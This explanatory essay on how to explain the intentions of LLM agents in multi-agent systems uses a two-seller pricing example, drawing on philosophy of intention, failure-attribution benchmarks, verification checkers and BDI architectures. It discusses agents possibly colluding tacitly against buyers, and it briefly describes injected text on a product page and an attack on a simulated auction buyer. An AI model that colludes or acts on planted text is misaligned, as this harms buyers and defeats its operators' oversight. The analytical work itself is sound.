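# Explaining the Intentions and Motives of AI Agents That Act Among Other Agents

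## What it means to ask what an AI agent intends

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Many recent agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a given text. In an LLM agent, the model chooses the actions, and other software connects it to tools such as a database or a payment system, to a memory, or to other agents. Companies use LLM agents to write code, answer customers, negotiate and trade, and the other party may also be an agent.

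When an AI agent does something unexpected, people tend to ask what it was trying to do and why, as they would about a person. Philosophers have long studied such questions, and they distinguish several things that people conflate in everyday talk about goals, intentions and motives.

### Where an agent's objective comes from

An LLM agent gets its objective in two stages. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts text well, then adjust them further to favour answers that people or automatic tests have scored highly. This gives the model dispositions, such as to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Later, whoever deploys the model gives it a prompt that describes the agent's purpose in ordinary language. The same weights can be used for thousands of jobs with different prompts. An agent's objective can therefore be looked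 for in its trained dispositions and in its prompt, and the two may differ.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, describe three steps between a person's wishes and an agent's behaviour, any of which can go wrong. The person has to work out her goals, convey them to the agent, and rely on the agent to translate them into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit also ask whose goals count, because an agent may serve its operator well and still harm everybody else. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so the label is partly a matter of convenience. For example, a robot may count as an agent while it operates and as a piece of metal once it is scrapped.

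A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act and affect one another, whether or not they share a purpose. Robots that clear orders together in a warehouse form such a system, and so do two rival bidding programs at an auction. *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems* (Horn, Hallin and colleagues, 2013) observes that people regularly describe the agents in these systems in terms of goals, beliefs and desires. An agent society is a narrower category, a lasting population of agents that pursue separate objectives under shared rules and influence one another over time. A few hundred selling agents that spend a year on the same marketplace could be a society, but two bidders that meet once are not.

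### Two sellers

Suppose two LLM agents, A and B, sell the same item on a marketplace for different owners. Each can charge 10 or 9, and each unit costs the seller 6. Every day, 100 buyers want one unit each and buy from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, half buy from each. If both agents charge 10, each sells 50 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 200. The daily profits are as follows.

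| | B charges 10 | B charges 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | A 200, B 200 | A 0, B 300 |
| **A charges 9** | A 300, B 0 | A 150, B 150 |

A's owner has instructed it to maximise the owner's profit. B is charging 10. A keeps its own price at 10. Why?

If trading lasted only one day, A's choice to stay at 10 would look like a mistake, because 9 earns A more whatever B does. Over a longer period it may not be one. Suppose B would match a cut, and both would then stay at 9. By cutting, A would earn 300 on the first day and 150 a day after that, compared with 200 a day at 10. The totals are equal after three days, at 600, and from the fourth day A's owner is worse off with the cut. So A may have been shrewd to stay at 10. It may also have an understanding with B at the expense of the buyers, who together pay 100 more a day than they would at 9. Or it may simply have repeated yesterday's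 price. We can't tell which from the price alone, because it is 10 in every case.

### Cause, goal, intention and motive

An everyday example shows how a cause, a goal, an intention and a motive differ. A man gets a phone call one evening, then drives to a pharmacy and collects his neighbour's medicine. The call is a cause of the trip because it helped bring it about. His goal is a state of affairs in which the neighbour has her medicine tonight. His intention is the plan he has committed himself to, which is to reach the pharmacy before it closes and bring the medicine back. This plan guides what he does on the way, so he takes the short road and doesn't stop for petrol. His motive is his further reason for making the trip. He may be fond of her, be repaying a kindness from last winter, or hope to inherit from her. A passenger could work out the goal and the intention from the route and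 the purchase, but not the motive, since the drive would be the same whichever of these motives he had.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A person who replies that he did not know he was doing the thing rejects the question. If he knocked a cup off the table because he was startled, he can answer it, but his answer gives a mental cause rather than a reason for acting. Anscombe denied that motives are causes, and she treated them as a wider class than intentions. The class includes backward-looking motives, such as revenge, and general motives, such as friendship, which put an action in a certain light.

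Many philosophers disagree with her about causes and hold that a person acts intentionally when an intention causes what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) shows that this view has its own problem, using the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, so it causes the shaking, yet he does not shake intentionally. Something similar can happen with software. Suppose A's owner writes such a long instruction to hold the price that the pricing script crashes, and yesterday's price of 10 stays up. The instruction caused the price to stay at 10, but A never followed it.

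In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps bad water into a house by moving his arm up and down. The same movement can also be described as replenishing the house's water supply and as poisoning the people inside. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's definition, that reply does not mark the poisoning as intentional, though she goes on to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees about the case, holding that he poisons them intentionally without having intended to. Anscombe's question bears on LLM agents because a language model will produce a fluent statement of its reasons whenever anyone asks for one.

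A's action also fits many descriptions. A posts the number 10, holds its price, leaves B with a profit of 200, and keeps the item expensive for the buyers. Even if A accurately forecast B's profit in its reasoning, that would not show that A intended B to have it. In *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of lectures on multi-agent systems, Payne (2013) gives the example of a dental patient who expects pain and intends to go, but does not intend to suffer.

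### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) approaches the question of whether a system such as A has goals by considering how we predict what it will do. He distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the system will work as its makers designed it to. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails, and we have to return to the physical stance.

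Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs. From this stance, one would explain why a chess computer leaves a knight alone by saying that it knows the capture would lose it a rook and does not want that.

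An observer of A can take any of the three stances. The physical stance would mean following currents through a data centre, which isn't feasible in practice. An observer taking the design stance might know that a script runs at six each morning, sends the model its instruction and B's latest price, and posts the number that comes back. This is enough to predict very well when a price will appear and that it will be 9 or 10, but it is harder to predict which. An observer taking the intentional stance supposes that A wants profit for its owner and believes that B would match a cut, and so predicts 10.

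It may seem that one could do this with anything. Dennett raises the objection himself. The lectern in his lecture room could be a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it does stay there. His reply is that this gives us no predictive power that we lacked before, whereas with people, animals and some computers it gives a great deal. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter. (Some researchers have tried to put a number on this, under the name of goal-directedness.)

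Dennett admits that the method cannot predict a stock trader's exact trades, though it can support a confident guess that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. He also accepts that two rival interpretations of the same system may do about equally well, but he thinks this hardly ever matters in practice with human beings. It matters more with A. A might want profit for its owner and expect B to match any price cut, or it might want the two sellers to earn as much as possible between them, which is 400 when both charge 10 and 300 in every other case. Both interpretations predict that A will charge 10 every day. Their predictions differ only in unusual conditions, such as a known last day of trading, when B has no chance to respond. A should then cut its price to 9 if it wants profit for its owner, but not if it wants the highest combined earnings.

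### Intention as commitment

Dennett's recipe uses beliefs and desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that it leaves out intentions, which are different from even very strong desires. In a passage that Payne quotes, Bratman gives the example of playing basketball. His desire to play this afternoon is merely a "potential influencer" of what he will do, and he still has to weigh it against his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons and plays when the afternoon comes.

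Different rational standards also apply to desires and intentions. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. People also sometimes form an intention when no desire is strongest, as when they choose one of several equally attractive options.

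Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* shows most clearly what an intention does once it is formed. In his example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His other plans rule out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he compares speed and cost only for those two. The intention helps determine which options he weighs, rather than being one more reason for or against them. Bratman thinks creatures like us need intentions because deliberation takes time and because we have to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves. For the same reasons, an intention must be fairly stable, and the default is not to reconsider it. It can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would have dropped on reconsidering it, if reconsidering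 would have been more trouble than it was worth.

Bratman also warns against inferring intentions from successful actions. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He hits one through skill, and surely hits it intentionally. But if he therefore intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the other, and he would have held two intentions that he knew were incompatible. Since the player's strategy was sensible, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target, though he was trying to hit each one.

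*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) rejects the idea that intentions are a separate kind of state and defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Still, Bratman's account has long been used in computing. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses it to sketch an agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. This design is an early relative of the belief–desire–intention (BDI) architectures, which store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data.

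The distinction makes a practical difference to A. In one version, the software calls the model afresh each morning, and each morning the model happens to choose 10. In another, A has settled on 10 until the end of the month, keeps a note of this in its memory, and orders stock on that assumption. Both versions charge 10 on an ordinary day, so the price alone can't distinguish them. But if A learned that B would be slow to react this week, the first version might well cut its price to 9, while the second might never reconsider. The note alone would be little evidence of a plan if the model ignored it when choosing the price.

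Researchers have taken five views of how to explain a choice like A's. The first is that an investigator who has the specification, the code and the logs needs no separate account of A's intentions. The second is that designers should build intentions into agents as explicit states, so that investigators can look up what A has committed itself to. The third is that intentions are public and lie in A's role as a seller, the norms of the marketplace and the commitments A has made to others. The fourth is that investigators should study A alone and infer what it intends from its choices under varied conditions or from the internal states of its model. The fifth is that the price of 10 arises from the dealings between A and B, and that the explanation has to start with those dealings.

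## The view that specification, code and logs suffice

When a machine does something unexpected, engineers usually trace the behaviour to a requirement, a component, an input or a fault. Suppose A's price stayed at 10 one morning because the pricing script had crashed overnight. An engineer who finds the crash can explain the price, knows what to repair, and can confirm the explanation by restarting the script, all without deciding whether A wanted anything.

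The first view extends this habit to all of A's conduct. The specification sets out what A must do, the code determines how it operates, and the logs record what it did. On this view, someone who has all three needs no further account of A's intentions, and talk of intentions is at best shorthand.

*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) develops a detailed version of this approach. Older traditions of agent programming start from an agent's beliefs and intentions, but this paper starts from what the agent may do, on whose authority, with which tools and memory, which actions need a person's approval, and what evidence will remain afterwards. These details are normally scattered across prompts, code, configuration files and logs. In the programming language Touba, developers declare them together for each agent, so that an investigator can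 connect an action with the person or rule that authorised it.

The view fits the claim that only operators, the people and companies that deploy AI agents, have intentions. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, write that no software agent yet sets its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*, hold that an agent is not truly autonomous if its goals come from outside. Such an agent can still have what Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call functional agency. It acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. An agent can therefore choose its means even if somebody else chose the end. A may work out for itself how to earn a profit, for example, though its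 owner set that goal.

Much of the claim's appeal is that if intentions stay with the operators, responsibility seems to stay with them too. In Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian compare machines to a dog whose owner is responsible when it bites a bystander. But the owner need not have intended the bite. People can therefore remain responsible for what A does whether or not A has intentions of its own, so the engineering view has to be judged by how well its methods explain A's conduct.

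### Four methods applied to seller A

A requirement is a statement that a finished system either satisfies or doesn't, and a test checks this by running the system on a chosen input. A's owner might require that A never charge less than the unit cost of 6, and that it charge 9 whenever B does, since at 10 it would sell nothing. Both requirements are easy to test, but the owner's actual instruction, to maximise profit, is much harder to test because the right price depends on how B will respond. Agent-oriented requirements methods, which describe a system through roles and dependencies, belong with the view that intentions lie in roles and commitments.

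Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will choose profitable prices, so Lo and colleagues put a checking program between the model and its tools and prove a property of that program instead. Before any tool runs, the checker compares the proposed action with the agent's permissions, its remaining quota and any approval it needs. No forbidden action has happened at the start, and at each later step the checker either refuses the proposed action or admits one that satisfies the rules, so no forbidden action has happened after any number of steps.

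This argument doesn't rely on the model's output, so the result holds even if the model malfunctions or an attacker controls its answers. It assumes that the rules are correct and that every action passes through the checker. It doesn't cover what a permitted tool does internally, or an attacker who takes over the computer running the checker. With such a checker, A's owner could prove that A will never sell below cost or send B a message. But the checker would allow both 9 and 10, so the proof doesn't explain why A chooses 10.

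Lo and colleagues also ran seven business tasks on seven models, using five methods of connecting the model to its tools and repeating each combination five times, for a total of 1,225 runs. With one Touba interface, six models completed all 35 of their runs and the seventh completed 30. With a second interface, under the same limits on authority, the models completed between 21 and 35 runs each. Models could evidently do useful work under strict limits. The experiment did not establish that Touba completes more tasks than rival frameworks, because the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

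Tracing works backwards from a particular action. A trace is a time-ordered record of one run, including the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and any messages. An investigator can see from A's trace whether the script called the model that morning, which price for B the model received, and whether A wrote to B. A message proposing to hold both prices at 10 would be strong evidence of an understanding between the sellers. Without such a message, the investigator has only B's price, A's price of 10 and perhaps a paragraph of reasoning, which may or may not be reliable.

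Monitoring applies the same records to an agent while it runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root-cause analysis and resolution. They distinguish anomalies inside one agent, such as faulty planning, from anomalies between agents, such as failed communication, and note that an agent can complete its task even though something went wrong along the way. *LumiMAS* (2025) is a framework for such monitoring in real time. A monitor on A would catch a missing price or a price of 100, but at a price of 10 A earns a steady profit and its owner has no cause for alarm, whatever the price costs the buyers.

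### How often investigators find the fault

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of LLM agents. They derived 14 types of failure from a close analysis of 150 traces, then used a language model to apply the labels at scale. Human annotators who used the scheme agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). System design problems made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% were problems between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's input, and 23.5% were missing or faulty checks of the result.

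These figures seem to support the engineers only in part. The largest group of failures concerns design, and changes to the design raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. But that group includes cases in which an agent disobeyed a written specification, and better documents would not have prevented all of those. A label such as "ignored another agent's input" describes a failure without giving its cause, and Cemri and colleagues found root causes harder to identify than in ordinary software. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests this is because a traditional program throws an error where it fails, whereas an LLM agent can carry on after a bad decision whose consequences appear many steps later.

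The search for that decision is the subject of a benchmark called Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. They define the target exactly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the run that results from correcting what agent i did at step t. The error at (i,t) is decisive if

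Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Three experts together spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Models identified the agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once. They were generally better at identifying the step when they went through the log one step at a time, but on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. The models were more useful for assessing failures in aggregate. In the one system that the researchers examined this way, all the methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

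Newer models do better, though the benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked the decisive step first in 45.2% of failed runs, compared with 21.1% for the best method based on the structure of the run. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed about half. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three 2026 models reading logs step by step were roughly 11% to 32% accurate on Who&When and a newer benchmark.

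A high score can also be misleading, because an investigator could sometimes get one without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a rule that always blames the last step is right 88% or 96% of the time on parts of a customer-service benchmark.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, object to the labels themselves, since an annotator's "decisive step" is a judgement and another repair might have worked equally well. They test a diagnosis by restoring the simulated world to its state just before the suspect step, substituting the action that the diagnosing model proposes, and letting the original agent continue. They do this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action, because the agent might have recovered anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If the new action leads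 to success four times out of five and the original action once, the score is 60 percentage points.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were too hard for every model. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so simply blaming the last step did not work here. They also had models supervise runs live, with a single chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterward but the weakest of five live supervisors, so being able to explain a failure evidently doesn't guarantee being able to prevent one.

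These results come from single agents in a simulated shop office, on failures chosen because they recurred reliably. The method also identifies an action that would have changed the outcome, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this action need not be the original cause. If somebody replayed A's month with a price of 9 instead of 10, the result would show how the price of 10 affected A's profits, but not why A chose it.

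### Behaviour that nobody wrote

An engineer can read the rule in a simple thermostat's program, such as "heat when the room is below 19 degrees". A's pricing script has no such rule for choosing between 9 and 10. The choice depends on the model's weights, which were set by training rather than written by a programmer, so the source code of the script and the model is a poor guide to what A will charge.

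Rahwan and Cebrian, who call for a science of machine behaviour that studies machines from the outside, argue in Nautilus that nobody can certify an AI agent as ethical by looking at its source code. Their reasons are that the internal states of neural networks are hard to interpret, companies keep their algorithms secret, and some behaviour appears only when an agent interacts with the world and with other agents. They add that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that there are limits to what anyone can establish about a program without running it.

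These reasons are not equally strong. Secrecy hinders outsiders but not the developer. Turing's and Church's results rule out a single procedure that settles such questions for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs, including the checker that Lo and colleagues describe. The difficulty of interpreting the weights is more serious, and the engineers' best reply is that the checker makes interpreting them unnecessary. If A can't sell below cost whatever the model outputs, nobody has to understand the model to be sure that A won't. This reply is persuasive for any harm that a rule can describe in advance, but the weights still matter when A chooses between two permitted prices.

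### Objectives in ordinary language

A's instruction to maximise profit is ambiguous because it sets no time period. If B would match any cut, A earns more over two days by cutting its price, but more over a week by staying at 10. An agent that followed the instruction faithfully could do either, so an investigator who compares the price with the instruction can't tell whether A complied.

In reply, engineers propose writing better instructions and checking them automatically. Wording does matter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of some 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) draw on a review of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents to recommend that software teams pair the instructions in an agent's configuration files with checks, decide which choices the agent must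 refer to a person, and record who approved what.

Such checks only cover choices that somebody thought of. Cheong and colleagues themselves give the example of a coding agent that adds a feature to a program and, in doing so, settles how long the feature keeps user data and whether personal data goes into the logs. A developer approves the change, but nobody may have made those choices deliberately. This complicates the claim that only operators have intentions. The operator is still answerable for the code, but an investigator won't find an operator's intention behind the storage period.

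### Variation and context

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so A might charge 10 on one run and 9 on the next with the same input. If it charges 10 with a probability of 80%, ten test runs will all produce 10 about 11% of the time, and the owner may wrongly conclude that A never cuts its price. A trace has a similar weakness because it records only one random outcome.

Engineers can respond by explaining the probability of an action instead of the single action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples a step many times from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide credit among steps that work together, though the validation so far uses artificial cases with known causes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead proposes redundancy and consensus. If A's owner asked the model five times and posted the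 majority price, the chance of posting 10 would rise from 80% to about 94%. This would make the price more predictable without explaining it any better. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that chance during training can also lead teams of adaptive agents to settle into different patterns of collaboration.

Context would be a problem even if the model always gave the same output for the same input, because the model's choice depends on all the text it receives, including notes in its memory and pages it has just read. If B's product page contained the sentence "Sellers here keep their price at 10", A might act on it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack on one buyer in a simulated auction leads to abnormally high bids, and the auction collapses. The bids alone would make the buyer look reckless, but an investigator who had the buyer's full input could find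 the attack.

Recording everything the model reads is largely enough to explain its actions after the event. It helps much less with prediction, since nobody can test every text that A might come across. A checker stops a planted sentence from causing a forbidden action, but it doesn't stop one from causing A to choose a price of 10, because that price is allowed.

### Other people's agents

So far the investigator has had access to the whole system. But A's owner can't see B's prompt, code or logs, which belong to a competitor. Most work on tracing assumes easier conditions. Cemri and colleagues based their categories of failure on systems in which the agents share a workspace and a central program coordinates them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information, and it finds failures outside those categories,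 such as one agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. Conversely, some failures of the shared systems, such as a reset of the common conversation, can't happen when each agent keeps its own record.

Even complete traces can leave out important information. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), existing diagnostic methods rely mainly on traces and don't explicitly account for which agents communicate with which. Luck and d'Inverno make the more general point that people who specify autonomous agents can't guarantee the effects of an interaction, and that the intentions of others can't always be recognised. A's specification can therefore state how A should respond to a price of 9, but not what B will do next.

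Engineers have an answer when someone controls the place where the agents meet. A marketplace's operator could require sellers to use a common message format and disclose certain records as a condition of access, and could keep its own log of every offer. This would make B's public conduct visible without anyone having to inspect its model. But the operator would still have to decide what to look for, and Lo and colleagues' proofs do not cover agents that share authority and act at the same time.

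### When every component meets its specification

Suppose an investigator obtains both sellers' records. Both scripts ran, neither agent sent a message, and each owner had asked for maximum profit. No component is faulty, but each agent keeps its price at 10 because it expects the other to match a cut, so the buyers pay more than they would at 9.

Safety engineers have long known that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes this and concludes that checks on components can't replace checks on the system. Darius and colleagues likewise hold that good behaviour in the parts doesn't ensure good behaviour in the whole, and include tacit collusion in an energy market among their scenarios. Miehling and colleagues argue that focusing on individual models leads developers to underestimate both the capabilities and the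 risks of such systems.

The engineers can answer that this is a missing requirement, and that anyone who wants competitive prices should make them a requirement on the marketplace and test A and B together. Some early evidence suggests that a system's design can help predict its failures. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of agents estimated probabilities. In one case, mutual criticism suppressed a minority view. In another, later agents in a chain expressed confidence without having checked the evidence from earlier ones. The paper says it "appears feasible" to predict such failures from the specification alone, though it illustrates them with only a few cases.

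This reply keeps the engineering method but now applies the requirement to the pair of sellers, so explaining why they fail it means describing how each responds to the other. The reply also assumes that somebody has the authority to set requirements for the marketplace and can say what a competitive price would be. The competitive price is easy to identify in the example, because the price can only be 9 or 10.

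### Faults, permissions and instructions

The engineering view works best for questions about what broke, what A was able to do, and what its owner told it. If the script crashed, the crash explains the price, and a theory about A's expectations of B would be wrong even if it fitted well. An investigator should therefore check for faults before she considers motives.

Permissions narrow the possible explanations further. If A had no means of sending messages, and all its actions passed through a sound checker, then A did not make an agreement with B by message, though the sellers might still have signalled to each other through their prices. If A did have a messaging tool, the trace would show whether A used it.

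The claim about operators is most convincing when it concerns their instructions. If the owner had written "never undercut B", that instruction would explain the price of 10 better than any goal of A's own, and the investigator would know to question the owner about the motive. The investigator could also delete the instruction, run A again and see whether the price changed. The case is harder when the owner asked only for profit, the script worked and nobody sent a message, because A could then have set either price and the instruction was compatible with both.

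## The view that intentions should be built into agents as explicit states

The owner's instruction and the logs may not show why A charges 10 when it could have charged 9. Some designers try to avoid this problem by giving an agent a belief–desire–intention (BDI) architecture, which implements Bratman's idea of intention as commitment in software. They program the agent to act on a stored intention, which an investigator can then look up.

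On this view, beliefs, desires and intentions are parts of the agent's program. A belief is a stored statement about the agent's surroundings and may be false. A desire is a stored objective and may conflict with other desires. An intention is the course of action the agent has chosen.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argue that an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires because the world changes while the agent thinks and acts. Their example is software that decides the order in which aircraft land. Decision theory would have the software work out the best order again whenever the wind shifts, but the wind may shift again before it finishes. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, even if that answer no longer made sense. To avoid both problems, the software has to store its current choice and reconsider it only when something important changes.

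### The BDI loop

A BDI agent repeats a cycle of steps. For seller A, a simple version might look like this.

```
repeat each morning:
    update beliefs from B's price and yesterday's sales
    if there is no current intention:
        generate options from beliefs and desires
        choose one option and store it as the intention
    select a plan that fits the intention and the beliefs
    carry out the plan's next step
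    reconsider: drop the intention if it has succeeded
                or has become impossible
```

Rao and Georgeff's own loop generates options from a queue of recent events on every pass. This version skips that step while the agent has an intention.

A plan in this sense is a recipe that a programmer wrote beforehand. It has an event that triggers it, a precondition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body of steps. Each step can be an action or a smaller goal that triggers another plan. The agent keeps the plans it is carrying out in a stack, so an investigator can see which step the agent is on and which larger plan that step serves.

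Suppose a developer rebuilds A in this way. On the first morning of a 30-day month, A records that B charges 10. It already has the belief that B will match any cut a day later, and its only desire is profit for its owner. It calculates that holding the price at 10 all month would earn 30 × 200 = 6,000 and that cutting to 9 would earn 300 + 29 × 150 = 4,650, so it stores "hold the price at 10 until day 30" as its intention. It then selects a plan whose trigger is a new day, whose precondition is that B charges at least 10, and whose body is to post 10 and order stock. On the second morning the intention is still in place and B still charges 10, so A posts 10 without comparing the totals again.

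If the owner asks on day 12 why A held the price, the program can print the answer from its stores. A held the price because it committed on day 1 to holding it until day 30. It committed because it believed B would match a cut and wanted profit for its owner. The owner can test this answer by changing the belief to "B never reacts" and running A again from day 1. A should then cut its price, since 300 a day is more than 200.

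This is the strongest case for the view. A's ordinary behaviour can't show whether it wants profit for its owner or the highest combined profit for both sellers, but in a BDI agent these are different entries in the store of desires. The investigator still has to check the code that uses the entry, because a careless programmer could label a formula "owner's profit" when it adds up both sellers' profits.

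Rao and Georgeff gave beliefs, desires and intentions each their own data structure because this helps when a system has to communicate with people or other software, and because they expected it to make systems easier to build and check. They do not claim that every system people describe in these terms needs such structures. They report that in one air-combat simulator, changing the pilots' tactics took two months with the old FORTRAN rules and less than a day once plans replaced them. This is good evidence that people can understand and edit plans, but it doesn't show whether the explanations people get from those plans are correct.

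### Goals that persist

An entry in an agent's state is an intention only if the agent treats it as a commitment, and logicians have tried to define what this involves. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), do so by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. According to a 1994 summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, has the goal that p become true, and keeps that goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

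Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version that includes the agent's reason, q, for having the goal. In their notation, agent x has a persistent goal p relative to q when all three of these conditions hold:

- BEL(x, ¬p)
- GOAL(x, ◇p)
- GOAL(x, ◇p) continues until BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, □¬p) or BEL(x, ¬q)

BEL(x, …) means that x believes something, ¬p means that p is false, ◇p means that p will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. For A, p might be "A has sold 1,500 units at 10" and q might be "the owner wants profit". If A learned that the owner no longer wanted profit, A could drop the goal even though the goal was still achievable.

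On this account, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action while believing throughout that it was doing it. The belief requirement excludes accidental success, as when the pricing script crashes and leaves yesterday's price in place.

Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman more closely and treat intention as a basic state that can't be reduced to beliefs and goals. They also object that in Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent must have as a goal anything it believes is inevitable, such as the sun rising.

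Their alternative also deals with side effects, such as the pain that a dental patient expects but does not intend. They represent beliefs, goals and intentions by sets of possible worlds. An agent believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all its goal worlds. Every belief world needs a matching goal world, but some goal worlds can match no belief world. The patient can therefore have a goal world in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly, even though she believes this will not happen. Because that goal world contains no pain, pain is not one of her goals. In the same way, A can be certain that buyers will pay more at 10 without having their loss as a goal, so an investigator would find the loss among A's beliefs but not among its intentions.

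### When an agent gives up

Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe three kinds of agent, which differ in when they drop an intention to bring about φ:

- A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes φ.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is still possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal.

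Suppose A intends to sell 1,500 units at 10 by day 30, and has sold 750 by the end of day 15. In one case, B then cuts its price to 9 for the rest of the month, and A learns that it can no longer reach its target. In another, B stays at 10, but the owner decides to close the business and tells A to drop the target and sell the stock quickly.

| | A can no longer reach the target | The owner no longer wants the target |
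|---|---|---|
| **Blind** | keeps the intention | keeps the intention |
| **Single-minded** | drops it | keeps the intention |
| **Open-minded** | drops it | drops it |

An open-minded agent drops the intention in the first case too, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that it can achieve its goals. If A were blindly committed, it would stay at 10 and earn nothing for 15 days, when it could have earned 15 × 150 = 2,250 by matching B. If the owner asks on day 20 why A is still charging 10, a full answer includes both the stored intention and what would have caused A to drop it.

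Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. They assume that every intention ends at some point, and a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true. An investigator who finds "target achieved" in A's records has therefore learned what A believed, and still has to check the sales to find out whether A met the target.

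They leave the choice of strategy to the designer. In OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, the agent that sets the landing order is single-minded. It keeps to an order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can arrive at its assigned time. If the wind shifts but the aircraft can still meet their times, the agent doesn't recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to.

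Singh, in *Intentions*, doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine how long an agent should persist, because the answer depends on the advantages and disadvantages of its actions and on the resources that computing takes. The doubt is reasonable in A's case. A can compare two monthly totals with almost no computation, so saving computation is a poor reason to commit itself for a month. Stock it has already ordered might be a better reason.

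### Motivations and where goals come from

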